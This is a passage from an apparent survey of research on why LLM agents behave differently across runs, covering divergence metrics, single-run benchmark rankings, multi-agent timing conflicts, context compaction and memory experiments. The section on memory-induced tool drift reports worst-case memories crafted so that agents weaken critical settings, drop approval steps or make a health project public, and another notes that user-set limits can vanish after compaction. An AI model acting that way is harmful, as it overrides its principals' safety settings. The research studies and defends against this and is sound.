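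A measure based on tool names would record no difference at that step, or if the shop's agent refunded order 1043 instead of 1042. Whether a different argument matters depends on the tool. A contact search that ignores capital letters returns the same results when only the capitalization changes, but a payment tool given a different order number refunds a different order.

### When runs separate

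In Mehta's HotpotQA experiment, Llama's runs diverged by the second step on 50.5% of questions, compared with 4–6% for Claude and GPT-5. Llama was right on 71.7% of questions where its runs diverged early and 85.8% where they diverged later. Mehta takes this to mean that the first search query largely determines the path.

Yagubyan also found that 60% of first divergences came in the first two steps, and suggested that operators could monitor only those steps. That advice does not carry over to long runs, because the first two steps made up most of a typical run in this experiment. Easy tasks averaged 1.9 tool calls and hard ones 3.0.

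Bjarnason and colleagues compared runs token by token and found that they usually diverged within the first 1% of the text. For one agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature 0. The first difference is the earliest point at which the outcomes could diverge, but it may only change the phrasing, and the step that decides the outcome may come much later.

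*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) describes failure as gradual drift and rules out a single pivotal mistake near the start. It compares successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task by how closely each followed the usual solution path. Successful runs stayed closer, by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference was undetectable at 10%, 25% and 50% of the way through the run and became significant only after 75%.

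The evidence for gradual drift is good, but it doesn't rule out early mistakes. An agent can make a poor search with the usual tool and continue along a normal-looking path until the missing information causes trouble. The Django runs fit this pattern, since the agents used the same tool and only the argument differed. Small differences are also hard to detect in the first tenth of a run because there is little to compare.

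A better way to find the decisive step is to look at the state where runs separate. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) did this for agents that use websites, by matching successful and failed runs at the last state they shared. For most agents, the most common first wrong step was opening the wrong item's page, which accounted for 33–79% of cases depending on the agent. An operator could, for example, make the agent check the item's name before continuing.

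Gupta, Bhatia and Li (2026), in *Agentic Systems Need Multi-Run Evaluation*, studied how repeated runs diverge in an agent that Adobe has deployed to answer questions about its products. They ran 739 questions ten times each. The agent found the right documentation page in at least one run for 69.4% of questions, but in all ten runs for only 50.9%. On average, a single run found it for 61.5% of questions.

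A language model then compared each pair of answers to the same question and judged that 8,092 of the 33,255 pairs, about a quarter, differed in meaning. For those pairs, Gupta and colleagues identified the first step at which the two runs acted differently.

| First difference between the two runs | Share of pairs with different answers |
|---|---|
| Number, type or wording of searches | 43.9% |
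| Text of the answer, after equivalent steps | 18.0% |
| Reasoning | 17.0% |
| Extra steps in one run | 12.2% |
| Choice of tools or document collections | 5.9% |
| Other | 3.0% |

The number of searches the agent sent out at once in its first round accounted for 20.1% of the pairs by itself. Gupta and colleagues suggest making that number a fixed function of the question, though they haven't tested this. The first difference isn't necessarily the cause of the different answer, and the percentages depend on the thresholds that define a difference. Even so, the table gives developers a starting point. Controlling the early steps wouldn't prevent every contradiction, because in 185 pairs the agent made directly contradictory factual claims after following the same process.

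### Comparing runs from the same history

When two runs separate at step 2, their actions at step 5 may differ because the agent is inconsistent or because it has read different things, and comparing those actions mixes the two effects. In *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) address this by starting both runs from an identical history and measuring how much their futures disagree.

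At each later step, a language model acts as a judge and compares the two actions. The score d is 0 if they are equivalent, 1 if they contradict each other and 0.5 if the relationship is unclear. Recursive Semantic Divergence (RSD) is the expected discounted sum of these scores over many pairs of runs from the history s:

RSD(s) = expected value of d(0) + γ·d(1) + γ²·d(2) + …

The divergence from one history is defined recursively as the immediate disagreement plus γ times the divergence from the histories that follow. The discount γ is 0.8 in the experiments, so later disagreements count for less and the total cannot exceed 5.

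Runs A and C of the refund agent both begin with the customer's message, so the first step scores 0. If the judge treats their policy searches as contradictory, the second step adds 0.8. At the third step, one run gives a refund and the other refuses, which adds 0.64 and brings the total to 1.44. Runs A and B would score 0 if the judge treated "refund faulty item" and "defective goods" as equivalent searches.

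The score can also penalize harmless differences because it pairs actions by their position in the run. Abichandani and colleagues describe one run that books a hotel and then a flight, and another that books the flight first. The judge marks the first two steps as contradictions and the final confirmations as equivalent, for a total of 1 + 0.8 + 0 = 1.8. This is higher than the 1.44 for a refund and a refusal.

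When GPT-4.1 judged 343 pairs of calls that used the same tool with different arguments, it also labeled 93.9% of them contradictory. This is compatible with Yagubyan's finding that such differences are benign, because GPT-4.1 judged whether the calls were equivalent, while Yagubyan's scoring checked whether the task succeeded.

Running an agent repeatedly from every history would take a lot of computation, so Abichandani and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict RSD from the history alone. They then trained existing language models further (fine-tuning), rewarding them for reaching histories with low predicted RSD. They tested models with 3 to 9 billion parameters on τ²-bench, which simulates airline customer service, and on ToolSandbox, a set of general tasks with tools.

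To measure consistency, the researchers ran each test task eight times and calculated the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the average) of the agent's progress. This coefficient fell in seven of eight combinations of model and benchmark. The largest reduction was 50.5%, for a 3-billion-parameter model on ToolSandbox. The agents' average final progress improved in all eight combinations.

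This measure of consistency improves when the average rises, even if the spread stays the same. For the 3-billion-parameter model on τ²-bench, average progress rose from 0.200 to 0.274, which alone would cut the coefficient by roughly 27%, most of the 30.9% reduction. The agent made more progress on average, but its runs may not have become much more alike.

Direct measurements of RSD, based on judging the fine-tuned agents' actual runs, gave mixed results. For a 7-billion-parameter model, RSD fell from 0.672 to 0.317 on ToolSandbox but barely changed on τ²-bench, going from 0.873 to 0.875. This was also the one pairing of model and benchmark in which the coefficient of variation rose. On one of the τ²-bench tasks, the model's average progress dropped from 0.375 to 0.125 and the standard deviation from 0.518 to 0.354, so the agent became less variable by failing more often. Each benchmark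 had only eight test tasks, so one such task can change the overall result.

### Rankings from a single run

Companies often choose a model by comparing benchmark scores, and many scores come from one run per task. Mehta simulated single-run rankings 10,000 times, each time drawing one of the ten recorded runs for each question and model and ranking the four models by accuracy. In 29.3% of the simulations, the order differed from the ranking based on all the runs.

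The figure reflects how close these models were. Claude led GPT-5 by 1.9 points and Llama led Gemini by 1.5, so a little luck could reverse the order within either pair. Ranking a model from the bottom pair above one from the top pair would take much more luck. A single run would seldom give the wrong order for models ten points apart.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured the same problem on a larger scale, with 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified. They combined three models, two sets of agent software and two temperature settings, and ran each combination ten times on all 500 tasks. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across combinations, and it persisted at temperature zero.

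By a standard statistical formula, an 80% chance of detecting a real difference δ between two agents at the usual 5% significance level requires about 15.7 × (σ/δ)² runs of the whole benchmark per agent, where σ is the standard deviation of an agent's score between runs. With the median σ of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point improvement takes 36. A 2-point gain measured from one run of each agent is therefore weak evidence of a real improvement.

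The total score can also be stable while results on individual tasks vary, because gains on some tasks cancel losses on others. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a scientific simulator, reports a case where the overall score had a standard deviation of 5.5 points while 59% of the questions flipped between right and wrong. An operator who cares about one kind of request would learn little from the total score.

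### Harmless variation and consistent mistakes

Experiments don't support treating variation between runs as a general measure of unreliability. Moshkovich and colleagues built a calculator from several cooperating agents and gave it 50 expressions, five times each. On purely mathematical expressions, execution flow varied by 63% (a coefficient of variation) and cost by 43%, but accuracy did not vary. When the problems were in ordinary language, flow varied by 64% and accuracy by 19%. Because the paths varied about equally in both cases, an operator could not have identified the stable results from path variation alone.

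Mehta ran 20 questions at three temperatures. At zero, Claude and Gemini used one sequence per question, down from about two at 0.7, and each model's accuracy varied by no more than two points across the three temperatures. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the coding model DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 but only 20.4% at zero, and its scores varied between runs by the same amount at both temperatures.

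Agents can also behave consistently across runs and still be wrong. In Mehta's experiment, each model gave a wrong majority answer while using at most two distinct action sequences on 5.5–10% of questions. These cases made up 61% of Claude's errors and 25% of Llama's. Majority voting over repeated runs therefore helped little, raising accuracy by at most two points with three runs per question. Mehta contrasts this with single answers from language models, where voting has improved accuracy by 5 to 17 points.

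*Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) found the same pattern in a system of several agents that answered questions about databases. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, three repeated runs gave the same outcome on 93% of tasks, including 28% that always failed. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, reports that the model Doubao scored 0.10 in all three runs of an expenses task. Two other models each had a best score of 0.80, but only one reached it reliably.

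Contradictory results from repeated runs are useful to an operator because at least one of them must be wrong. When only the paths differ, the operator has to check whether the difference matters. Mehta also found that low agreement can help flag likely failures.

### Shared databases, changing tools and other agents

Mehta's analysis assumes that runs are independent, and notes that a database modified by earlier runs would break this assumption. If the shop did not restore its order database between runs, run A would issue the refund and the agent in run B would find that the customer had already received it, so the paths would differ because the task had changed. Yagubyan acknowledges that simulated tools with fixed outputs may make agents look more consistent than they are in practice.

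These experiments also keep the tools fixed, so they can't show how an agent responds when a tool changes, for example when the shop's policy index is updated during the day. An operator who sees more variation in live use than in testing can't assume that the model is the cause.

Other agents can change the environment while a run is in progress. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang et al., 2026) describes two agents working on the same cluster, a group of computers that hosts many services. Agent A had to repair several services that a faulty update had left on the wrong software version. Agent B had to create a test copy of one service, using its current version. Agent A listed the faulty services before the copy existed, and agent B read the version number before A had repaired it. As a result, the copy contained the faulty version, although both agents had followed their instructions and reported success.

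This would not have happened if the agents had worked one after the other, in either order. The outcome depended on timing, which neither the agents' instructions nor their models controlled. Lyu and colleagues tested ten sets of tasks in which agents competed for the same resources, and uncoordinated agents produced a correct result in 13% of trials. They chose these tasks to create conflicts, so the figure doesn't estimate how often conflicts occur in ordinary use. Their system notifies an agent when another agent changes something it has read, and the notified agent then repairs the affected steps. Its correctness was within 5% of that achieved by running the agents one at a time.

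In *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026) had committees of five agents debate a policy question for 20 rounds and then choose one of three options. In one experiment, they made the model deterministic, so repeating a debate gave exactly the same transcript. They then used 20 versions of the question with the same meaning but different wording or formatting. The debates diverged over the rounds, and in many cases the committee reached a different decision. Decisions were often less sensitive to the wording when the agents judged independently.

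In a second experiment, Shimao and colleagues used commercial models at temperature zero and repeated the same question about 20 times. They measured how far apart the committees' average preferences were in each round, and fitted an exponential growth rate λ to that distance from round 3 to round 20. The table gives results for one health policy question, with growth over those 17 rounds calculated as e^(17λ).

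| Committee | λ | Growth in distance, rounds 3–20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no roles | 0.022 | 1.5 times |
| One model, a role for each agent | 0.054 | 2.5 times |
| Different models, no roles | 0.095 | 5.0 times |
| Different models, a role for each agent | 0.052 | 2.4 times |

Roles increased divergence in a committee with one model and reduced it in a committee with several, so the experiment doesn't yield a simple rule for designing stable groups. Policy questions like these have no single right answer, so the results show that decisions were unstable but not that any of them were worse. In all four scenarios that Shimao and colleagues tested, debates diverged more slowly when each agent was given only the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15.

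## Controlled memory experiments: how stored experience changes behaviour

Execution paths can diverge early even when every run starts from the same state. Memory experiments keep the model fixed and change the stored memory in that starting state. Researchers give an agent different records, or let it accumulate its own, and measure how its behavior changes. Sampling still adds noise, so the more careful studies repeat each condition and report the spread of results.

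Developers add memory because an agent without it can't learn from earlier runs. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a debugging assistant that crashes the software with a fix on Friday and tries the same fix again on Monday. Memory usually improves results in experiments, but it can also carry mistakes and irrelevant details into later runs.

### The memory cycle

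External memory changes in a cycle. For the refund agent, the steps could be:

1. The agent finishes a run, and its software writes a record of the request, the steps and the outcome.
2. A language model summarizes one or more records as a short lesson, such as "check whether the item is faulty before applying the 30-day limit".
3. The software stores the record, the lesson or both, and may merge them with older entries or delete some.
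4. When a new request arrives, the software retrieves the entries most similar to it and adds them to the context.
5. The agent acts on the request with those entries in its context.
6. The software writes a record of the new run, and the cycle starts again.

Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe this cycle with two stores. M holds the records of past runs, and S holds the lessons, which they call abstractions. After task k, the software adds a record to M:

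M(k+1) = M(k) ∪ {(task, execution path, outcome)}

For a new task, a retrieval function R selects entries from both stores, up to a limit B, and the agent reads them as part of its context C:

C(k) = R(task, M(k) ∪ S(k), B)

The model's parameters never change, so anything the agent learns has to come through M and S.

Retrieval usually compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The standard measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. A customer's message has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). The record of an earlier refund for faulty headphones has (0.8, 0.6), so its similarity to the message is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. A record about a late parcel has (1, 0) and a similarity of 0.6. If the software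 retrieves one record, it picks the headphones refund.

If the software now stores a note about a customer who claims too often, with the embedding (0.5, 0.87) and a similarity of 0.99, the agent reads that note instead, although the headphones record is still in the store. Adding an entry can therefore change the agent's behavior as much as deleting one.

### Memory within a run

During a run, the context serves as the agent's memory, and many agents, including Codex, shorten it when it gets too long. In this process, called compaction, the agent pauses, a model writes a summary, the summary replaces the context, and the agent resumes (*Slipstream*, 2026). *Parallel Context Compaction for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Serving* (2026) reports that compaction removes 90–99% of the context's tokens and that the model may not keep the same information each time. Two runs with identical histories could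 therefore continue from different summaries.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how much compaction affects results in *CompAct-Bench*. They collected 200 tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts: 79 web searches, 96 software fixes and 25 office tasks. They stopped one successful run of each task a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through and had a model summarise the history in about 10% of its length. The agent then continued with the summary in place of the history, and could take no more steps than the original run had needed. They tested twelve models as summarisers and used the same agent to finish all tasks of a given kind.

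After compaction, the agents completed 56.7% of the tasks on average. They completed 68.5% with summaries by Claude Opus 5, the best of the twelve summarizers, and 46.0% with summaries by the weakest. Compaction may not explain all of the loss. An agent that solves a task 90% of the time has a 73% chance of solving it three times in a row, so a task that passed the filter could still fail later without any compaction. The step limit also penalizes an agent that has to look something up again. The gap of 22.5 percentage points between the best and worst summarizers is stronger evidence that the summaries affect performance, because only the summaries differed.

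When compaction came later in the run, search became harder and coding became easier. Chen and colleagues suggest that a coding agent's progress is saved in the files it has edited, which compaction doesn't change, whereas a search agent's evidence exists only in its context. To test this, they ran the coding agent with neither history nor summary, starting from either the partly edited code or the original code.

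| Progress at compaction | Search, with summary | Coding, with summary | Coding, no summary, edited code | Coding, no summary, original code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

At the 75% mark, the edited code added 56.3 points without any summary. At the 25% mark, agents did slightly worse with a summary than without one. If the refund agent has already issued a refund, the payment database still records it after compaction. But a customer's remark that the headphones stopped working exists only in the conversation, so the agent loses it if the summary leaves it out.

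Chen and colleagues found that summaries cause failure in two main ways. If a summary omits information, the agent tends to repeat work until it runs out of steps. If it distorts information, for example by presenting tentative evidence as a conclusion, the agent tends to stop too early. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) describes a related problem, in which the model writes its own plan into the summary and the agent later can't tell the plan from an established fact. For example, the refund agent's summary might read "refund refused, tell the customer" when the agent had only been considering a refusal. The paper surveys 29 compaction prompts from widely used agent systems and finds that most ask for decisions and next steps, which makes many systems prone to this mistake.

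Compaction can still help, because a session fails when its conversation no longer fits in the model's context window. *Bud ContextCompact 2.0* (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model on 100 real software problems and found that compaction raised its success rate on long sessions by 12.3 points. The gain was only just statistically significant (p = 0.043) and disappeared under a tight time limit.

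More elaborate compaction methods may not help much. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) compared five methods with four leading models on three benchmarks of long tasks. None consistently beat the default of letting the model summarize its own context, nor did saving the full context to a file the agent could consult. The paper also cites earlier findings that limits set by the user often don't survive compaction. An instruction such as "ask staff before refunding more than $100" could disappear halfway through a run, so an operator would do better to add such rules again after each summary.

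### How a faulty rule can return after deletion

Suppose the refund agent's external memory contains the rule "refuse refunds after 30 days", because a summary left out the exception for faulty items. The agent retrieves the rule, refuses a refund to a customer whose headphones failed after six weeks, and closes the case without any software error. The software stores the run, and later a model summarizes recent runs, finds several refusals after 30 days and writes the same rule again. The rule would come back even if staff had deleted the first version, because the runs it shaped are still in memory. Wang and colleagues call this error reproduction.

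Wang and colleagues break the probability that a faulty rule in memory leads to another being stored in one round of summarizing into three factors. The first, q, is the probability that the summarizer reads a run in which the agent had a faulty rule in its context. The second, α, is the probability that the summarizer then writes a faulty rule, and the third, η, is the probability that the software stores it. The overall probability is q × α × η. If 40% of rounds include such a run, half of those produce a faulty rule and the software stores 80% of the faulty rules, 16% of rounds add one to memory in this way. An operator can reduce q by excluding suspect runs, or η by checking each rule before storing it. The formula covers only one round, and Wang and colleagues don't claim that errors must grow over many rounds.

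Wang and colleagues compared four designs for external memory. One stored records of past runs, one stored abstractions such as rules and summaries, and one stored both. The fourth, which they call Anti-Persistence, stored only the records. For each task, it either gave the agent relevant records unchanged or had a model write new guidance from them, and it deleted that guidance when the task ended.

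The researchers tested three open models (Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-Coder-Next and Gemma 4 31B) on three benchmarks: household tasks in a text game (ALFWorld), shopping in a simulated store (WebShop), and simple science experiments (ScienceWorld). Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks, updating its memory along the way. After each round, they froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks. The table gives success rates after the tenth round.

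| What the agent stores | Average of nine settings | Llama, ScienceWorld | Gemma, ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.6% | 9.4% | 44.2% |
| Records of runs | 53.5% | 20.0% | 51.7% |
| Abstractions | 49.0% | 18.9% | 46.7% |
| Both | 49.3% | 7.2% | 56.3% |
| Records, with guidance discarded after use | 59.9% | 30.6% | 54.1% |

The paper's title is broader than its results. Across the four designs and nine settings, agents with memory outscored an agent without it in 35 of 36 comparisons. The exception was Llama on ScienceWorld when it stored both kinds of entry. Storing abstractions as well as records did worse on average than storing records alone, with a lower score in seven of the nine settings. Gemma did best on ScienceWorld when it stored both, but the lead of 2.2 points over Anti-Persistence is small compared with the latter's standard deviation of 6.3 points across three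 repetitions.

A more controlled comparison used the Anti-Persistence design throughout and changed only whether the software kept the guidance after the task. Discarding the guidance gave better results in all four settings, by 28.0 percentage points for Llama on ALFWorld (54.7% against 26.7%) but only 3.3 for Qwen on the same tasks. This is good evidence that storing abstractions can lower performance, especially with a weaker model.

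The evidence that error reproduction causes the loss is weaker. Wang and colleagues marked a rule as suspect if the agent's success rate was at least 5 points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on other tasks. In most of the six settings they examined, new rules drawn from runs with a suspect rule in the agent's context were more likely to be suspect than other rules, by as much as 55 points. However, a good rule for difficult tasks would also look suspect, because the agent often fails those tasks anyway. Wang and colleagues accept that they found only an association, and the published figures don't include the number of rules in each group.

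They also tested the immediate effect of a wrong rule by giving Qwen prepared instructions for 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. The success rate was 23% with no instructions, 40% with correct ones and 20% with wrong ones. Compared with having no instructions, Qwen completed about five more tasks with correct ones and about one fewer with wrong ones. A single bad rule may therefore do less damage than its potential to spread suggests, but this test was too short to measure any spread.

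### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the agent's own failed runs could introduce mistakes into memory. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, removed that source of error by building memory from correct solutions. They chose 19 ARC-AGI puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. In these puzzles, the solver has to infer a rule from a few example grids.

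When the model wrote its lessons from all 19 solutions at once, accuracy stayed at 100%, even after 50 rounds of refreshing them. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round. The evidence was the same in both cases, so the repeated rewriting must have caused the drop.

Zhang and colleagues then repeated the process ten times with 33 puzzles that the model could solve without memory. Its average accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten, each with a standard deviation of about 5 points. This test is fairer than the first, which started from 100% only because the researchers had picked puzzles that the model had already solved. The 20-point drop is still far larger than the variation between repetitions.

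Stronger agents followed a similar pattern in a 400-step test in which they could inspect, revise and delete any entry in their own memory.

| Model | No memory | Peak | Step 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

All four models improved at first, so memory would have seemed to help in a short trial. Claude Sonnet 5 finished 8 points above its score without memory, but the other three finished at or below theirs.

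Zhang and colleagues trace the decline to three mechanisms. The model sometimes groups unrelated cases under one lesson, as the refund agent would if it wrote a single rule for late parcels and faulty goods. It also drops the conditions that limit a lesson, so "refund within 90 days if the item is faulty" becomes "refund within 90 days". If it sees many near-identical cases, it writes lessons that fit only those.

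Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*, studied how changing tasks affect self-evolving agents, which rewrite their own instructions, skills or memory as they go. They call it capability erosion when an update for new tasks makes an agent worse at old ones. In their memory experiment, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 nano kept a file of strategy notes while their parameters stayed fixed. The agents first built up notes on probability, basic algebra and number theory, using 30 problems in each subject, and then updated them while solving geometry problems.

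Average accuracy on the older subjects fell from 83.9% to 81.6%, but only to 83.3% when the software protected notes that had repeatedly proved useful. This suggests that new notes can interfere with old ones. However, a loss of 2.3 points is about five problems in every 200, and the experiment used one random seed and two small models, so it provides little basis for estimating how much accuracy an operator would lose in practice.

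A stored fact can also change its meaning gradually. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, call this semantic drift. In their example, a user says "I like mild spicy food". One summary shortens this to "likes spicy food", a later one strengthens it to "loves very spicy food", and the agent ends up recommending wings made with one of the hottest chilies. They define the drift δ after T updates as

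δ = 1 − sim(E(M_T), E(K))

where M_T is the current memory, K is the true information, E produces an embedding and sim is cosine similarity. A value of 0 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction.

Lam and colleagues propose a definition of semantic drift, a design for controlling it and some hypotheses for others to test, but they did not measure it. Their definition may also miss important changes, because texts that differ by one number can have very similar embeddings. "Refund within 30 days" and "refund within 90 days" could have a drift score close to 0 although they lead to opposite decisions. Zhang and colleagues come closer to measuring drift, but they measured the agent's success, not the change in meaning.

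### Irrelevant memories in tool calls

An accurate memory can still cause a mistake if the agent applies it where it doesn't belong. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, studied how remembered personal preferences change the arguments of an agent's tool calls in work tasks. In one scenario, the agent remembers that the user likes to skim novels. When the user asks it to merge a large product catalog, it sets the validation mode to "quick" instead of "comprehensive".

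The study used 105 scenarios covering seven professional fields, including healthcare, finance and law, and five traits: impatience, thrift, a preference for simplicity, tolerance of risk, and dislike of supervision. Each agent ran every scenario under three conditions: no memories, neutral memories about everyday life, and memories that reflected one of the traits. A check based on fixed rules then counted the critical parameters that changed from their no-memory value to a worse one, such as a shorter timeout or a missing approval step.

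With trait-related memories, the share of critical parameters that got worse ranged from 0.38 to 0.83 across eight models, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 with neutral memories. The content of the memories therefore mattered much more than their presence. The effect persisted when three common memory systems stored and retrieved the preferences. These systems often dropped the personal context, so a remark about reading novels could become a general instruction to work quickly.

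These figures come from worst cases. For each scenario, a model revised the text over four attempts to maximise drift in GPT-5.2, and the researchers kept the most effective version. Dabas and colleagues therefore say they measured how susceptible the agents are, not how often this happens in use. Some memories also shared words with the tools' settings, which strengthened the effect. Swapping memories between scenarios to remove these overlaps reduced the excess over neutral memories from 0.430 to 0.177 for GPT-5.4, but only from 0.742 to 0.632 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. All eight models are older than the strongest current ones, which may be more or less susceptible.

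To find out why this happens, the researchers examined the internal activity of one model, Llama 3.3 70B. The irrelevant memories shifted its activity in the same direction as an explicit instruction to be hasty or cheap. When the researchers pushed the activity the opposite way, the correct value came back in 49 of 66 cases. This is fairly strong evidence that the model treated a personal preference as an instruction.

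To find out whether real tools have vulnerable settings, Dabas and colleagues used a language model to scan 6,062 tools on 288 servers in a public registry. It flagged 608 (10%). They then tested copies of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged tools, and produced drift in 42 of the flagged tools and 3 of the unflagged ones. In one case, a project containing regulated health software became public instead of private. They used the same worst-case method, so the audit shows which tools could be affected but not how often users encounter the problem.

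A note that the shop's manager "hates waiting" might lead the refund agent to choose a quick identity check instead of a full one. The refund would go through, and the run would differ from a correct one only in its arguments.

Neither defense that Dabas and colleagues tried was fully effective. Telling GPT-5.4 to ignore irrelevant memories cut the share of worsened parameters from 0.50 to 0.33, still well above the 0.07 with neutral memories. A separate model that filtered memories by relevance removed every harmful one from the benchmark, but on harder cases it kept only 61% of the relevant memories and let through about 10% of the irrelevant ones.

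### Changing what the agent stores

Much of the harm depends on choices that developers can change. *Remember Me, Refine Me* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) presents ReMe, a memory system that selects and removes entries as the agent works. A model extracts short lessons from past runs, a second check rejects inaccurate or useless ones, and the software discards near-duplicates. For each new task, ReMe retrieves the five most relevant lessons and a model adapts them to the task.

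The researchers tested ReMe on two tool-use benchmarks, AppWorld and the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). The table gives average success rates across both.

| Model | No memory | ReMe, memory fixed after training | ReMe, memory updated during use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 27.7% | 30.8% | 34.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 35.6% | 38.6% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40.9% | 43.8% | 49.1% |

Updating the memory during use gave better results than keeping it fixed, which seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that updates eventually cause harm. But ReMe adds selected lessons and deletes poor ones, while Zhang and colleagues' agents repeatedly rewrote the same text. Zhang and colleagues also followed some agents long enough to see an early improvement turn into a decline. Cao and colleagues report final scores, which can't rule out a later decline.

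Much of ReMe's gain on BFCL came from choosing what to store. Qwen3-8B succeeded on 40.33% of tasks without memory and 40.83% when it stored lessons from every run, including failures. Storing lessons only from successful runs raised the success rate to 44.33%. Cao and colleagues suggest that a single failed run gives the model too little information to work out what went wrong. Having the agent retry failed tasks and keep only the lessons that led to success, then deleting lessons with a poor record, raised the rate to 45.17%.

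The deletion rule removes a lesson if the agent has retrieved it at least five times and succeeded in no more than half of those runs. It has the same weakness as Wang and colleagues' test for suspect rules. It may delete a lesson that was helping with a kind of task the agent usually fails.

Two other memory systems in the comparison sometimes did worse than no memory. On AppWorld, Qwen3-8B succeeded on 15.0% of tasks without memory, 13.0% with A-Mem, 11.5% with LangMem and 24.7% with ReMe. A general claim that memory helps or harms agents is therefore of little use in predicting how a particular product will perform.

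Several studies support keeping the original records. Zhang and colleagues found that giving agents raw records of past runs worked about as well as most of the methods that turned them into lessons. When agents could choose whether to keep records or rewrite them, they mostly kept them, and were twice as accurate as agents that had to rewrite. However, the store grows with every run, and the agent can read only a few records at a time. Records can also contain mistakes. Under Anti-Persistence, temporary guidance can still influence a run, and the record of that run may shape guidance for a later task.

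Checking rules before storing them helped in one setting and did harm in another. Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 assess each new rule, which raised the WebShop success rate of an agent that stored only abstractions from 38.7% to 46.0%. When they added the approved rules to Anti-Persistence, its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%.

Lam and colleagues propose keeping an append-only log of the original observations alongside the working memory, and periodically correcting the memory against it. They argue that if each update adds an error of at most ε, then T updates add at most T × ε, whereas correction every N updates limits the total to roughly N × ε. With an ε of 0.0005, 1,000 updates could add an error of up to 0.5, but correction every 20 updates would limit it to about 0.01. The lower limit depends on the correction working. Both figures are upper limits, so they don't show that uncorrected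 memory drifts that far.

### Diverging copies and past decisions

Moshkovich and Zeltyn's claim that copies of an agent accumulate different knowledge has some experimental support. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on ALFWorld, agents scored 17 to 38 points lower when they processed the same experience in batches rather than all at once. Two copies of the refund agent could therefore diverge just by handling the same cases in a different order, and in practice they would also handle different cases.

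Swapping agents' memories gives more direct evidence that stored experience affects behavior. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of fifty agents. The researchers swapped the memory and conversation state of two agents and restarted the simulation from a saved point. Each of the two then acted according to the state it had received. Some patterns still recurred, such as the agents mixing widely at first and then settling into a small number of lasting pairs, which happened in all ten repetitions.

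A test at release therefore measures the agent with the memory it had that day. Suppose the shop tests its refund agent in January and approves it with a success rate of 90%. By June the agent has handled thousands of cases and rewritten its notes many times, but its model, instructions and version number have not changed. Its success rate may have gone up or down. To find out, the shop would need to rerun the January tests with a copy of the June memory, since using the January memory would only confirm the old result. It would also need to prevent the tests from writing to the live memory, as Wang and colleagues did by freezing memory during evaluation.

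A saved context is enough to replay a single model call, but rerunning a whole case takes more, because the agent may search its memory differently the second time. The shop would need to recover:

- the external memory as it stood at that moment, including entries that someone has since deleted;
- any summary that had replaced part of the context;
- the embedding model and the retrieval settings, which determine the entries that the agent receives;
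- usage counts and success scores, if the software uses them to select or delete entries;
- the model version, the instructions and the results that the tools returned.

The shop would have to save the lessons themselves, either by copying the whole memory before each run or by logging every change in order. The original records would not be enough, because a language model wrote the lessons from them and might write different ones a second time. A complete log also retains personal data that a customer may ask the shop to erase.

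Suppose Wednesday's customer from the first set of refund runs complains on Friday, after staff have deleted the note that led to the agent's decision. If the shop has kept no earlier copy of the memory, rerunning the case may produce a refund and leave Wednesday's decision unexplained. Wang and colleagues' experimental software recorded which stored abstractions were in the context during each run, and kept their identifiers even after the abstractions were deleted. With a similar record and a saved copy of the note's text, the shop could find the cause of Wednesday's decision.

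## Theory: how uncertainty adds up over a run

Sampling, tool results and stored memories can all affect the same run, so operators need to know how their effects combine. Probability theory can describe both how unpredictable a run is and how likely it is to succeed. A highly unpredictable run can still be likely to succeed.

### A run as a chain of random draws

Oh and colleagues write a run as a chain of actions (A), observations (O) and environment states (E), where a state is the run's log together with the database behind the tools. A run starts with the task E(0) and the user's first message O(0). Each turn i then has three parts:

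1. The agent draws an action A(i) from a probability distribution that depends on E(i−1) and O(i−1).
2. The software updates the state to E(i) by a fixed rule.
3. A user or tool returns an observation O(i), whose distribution depends on A(i) and E(i).

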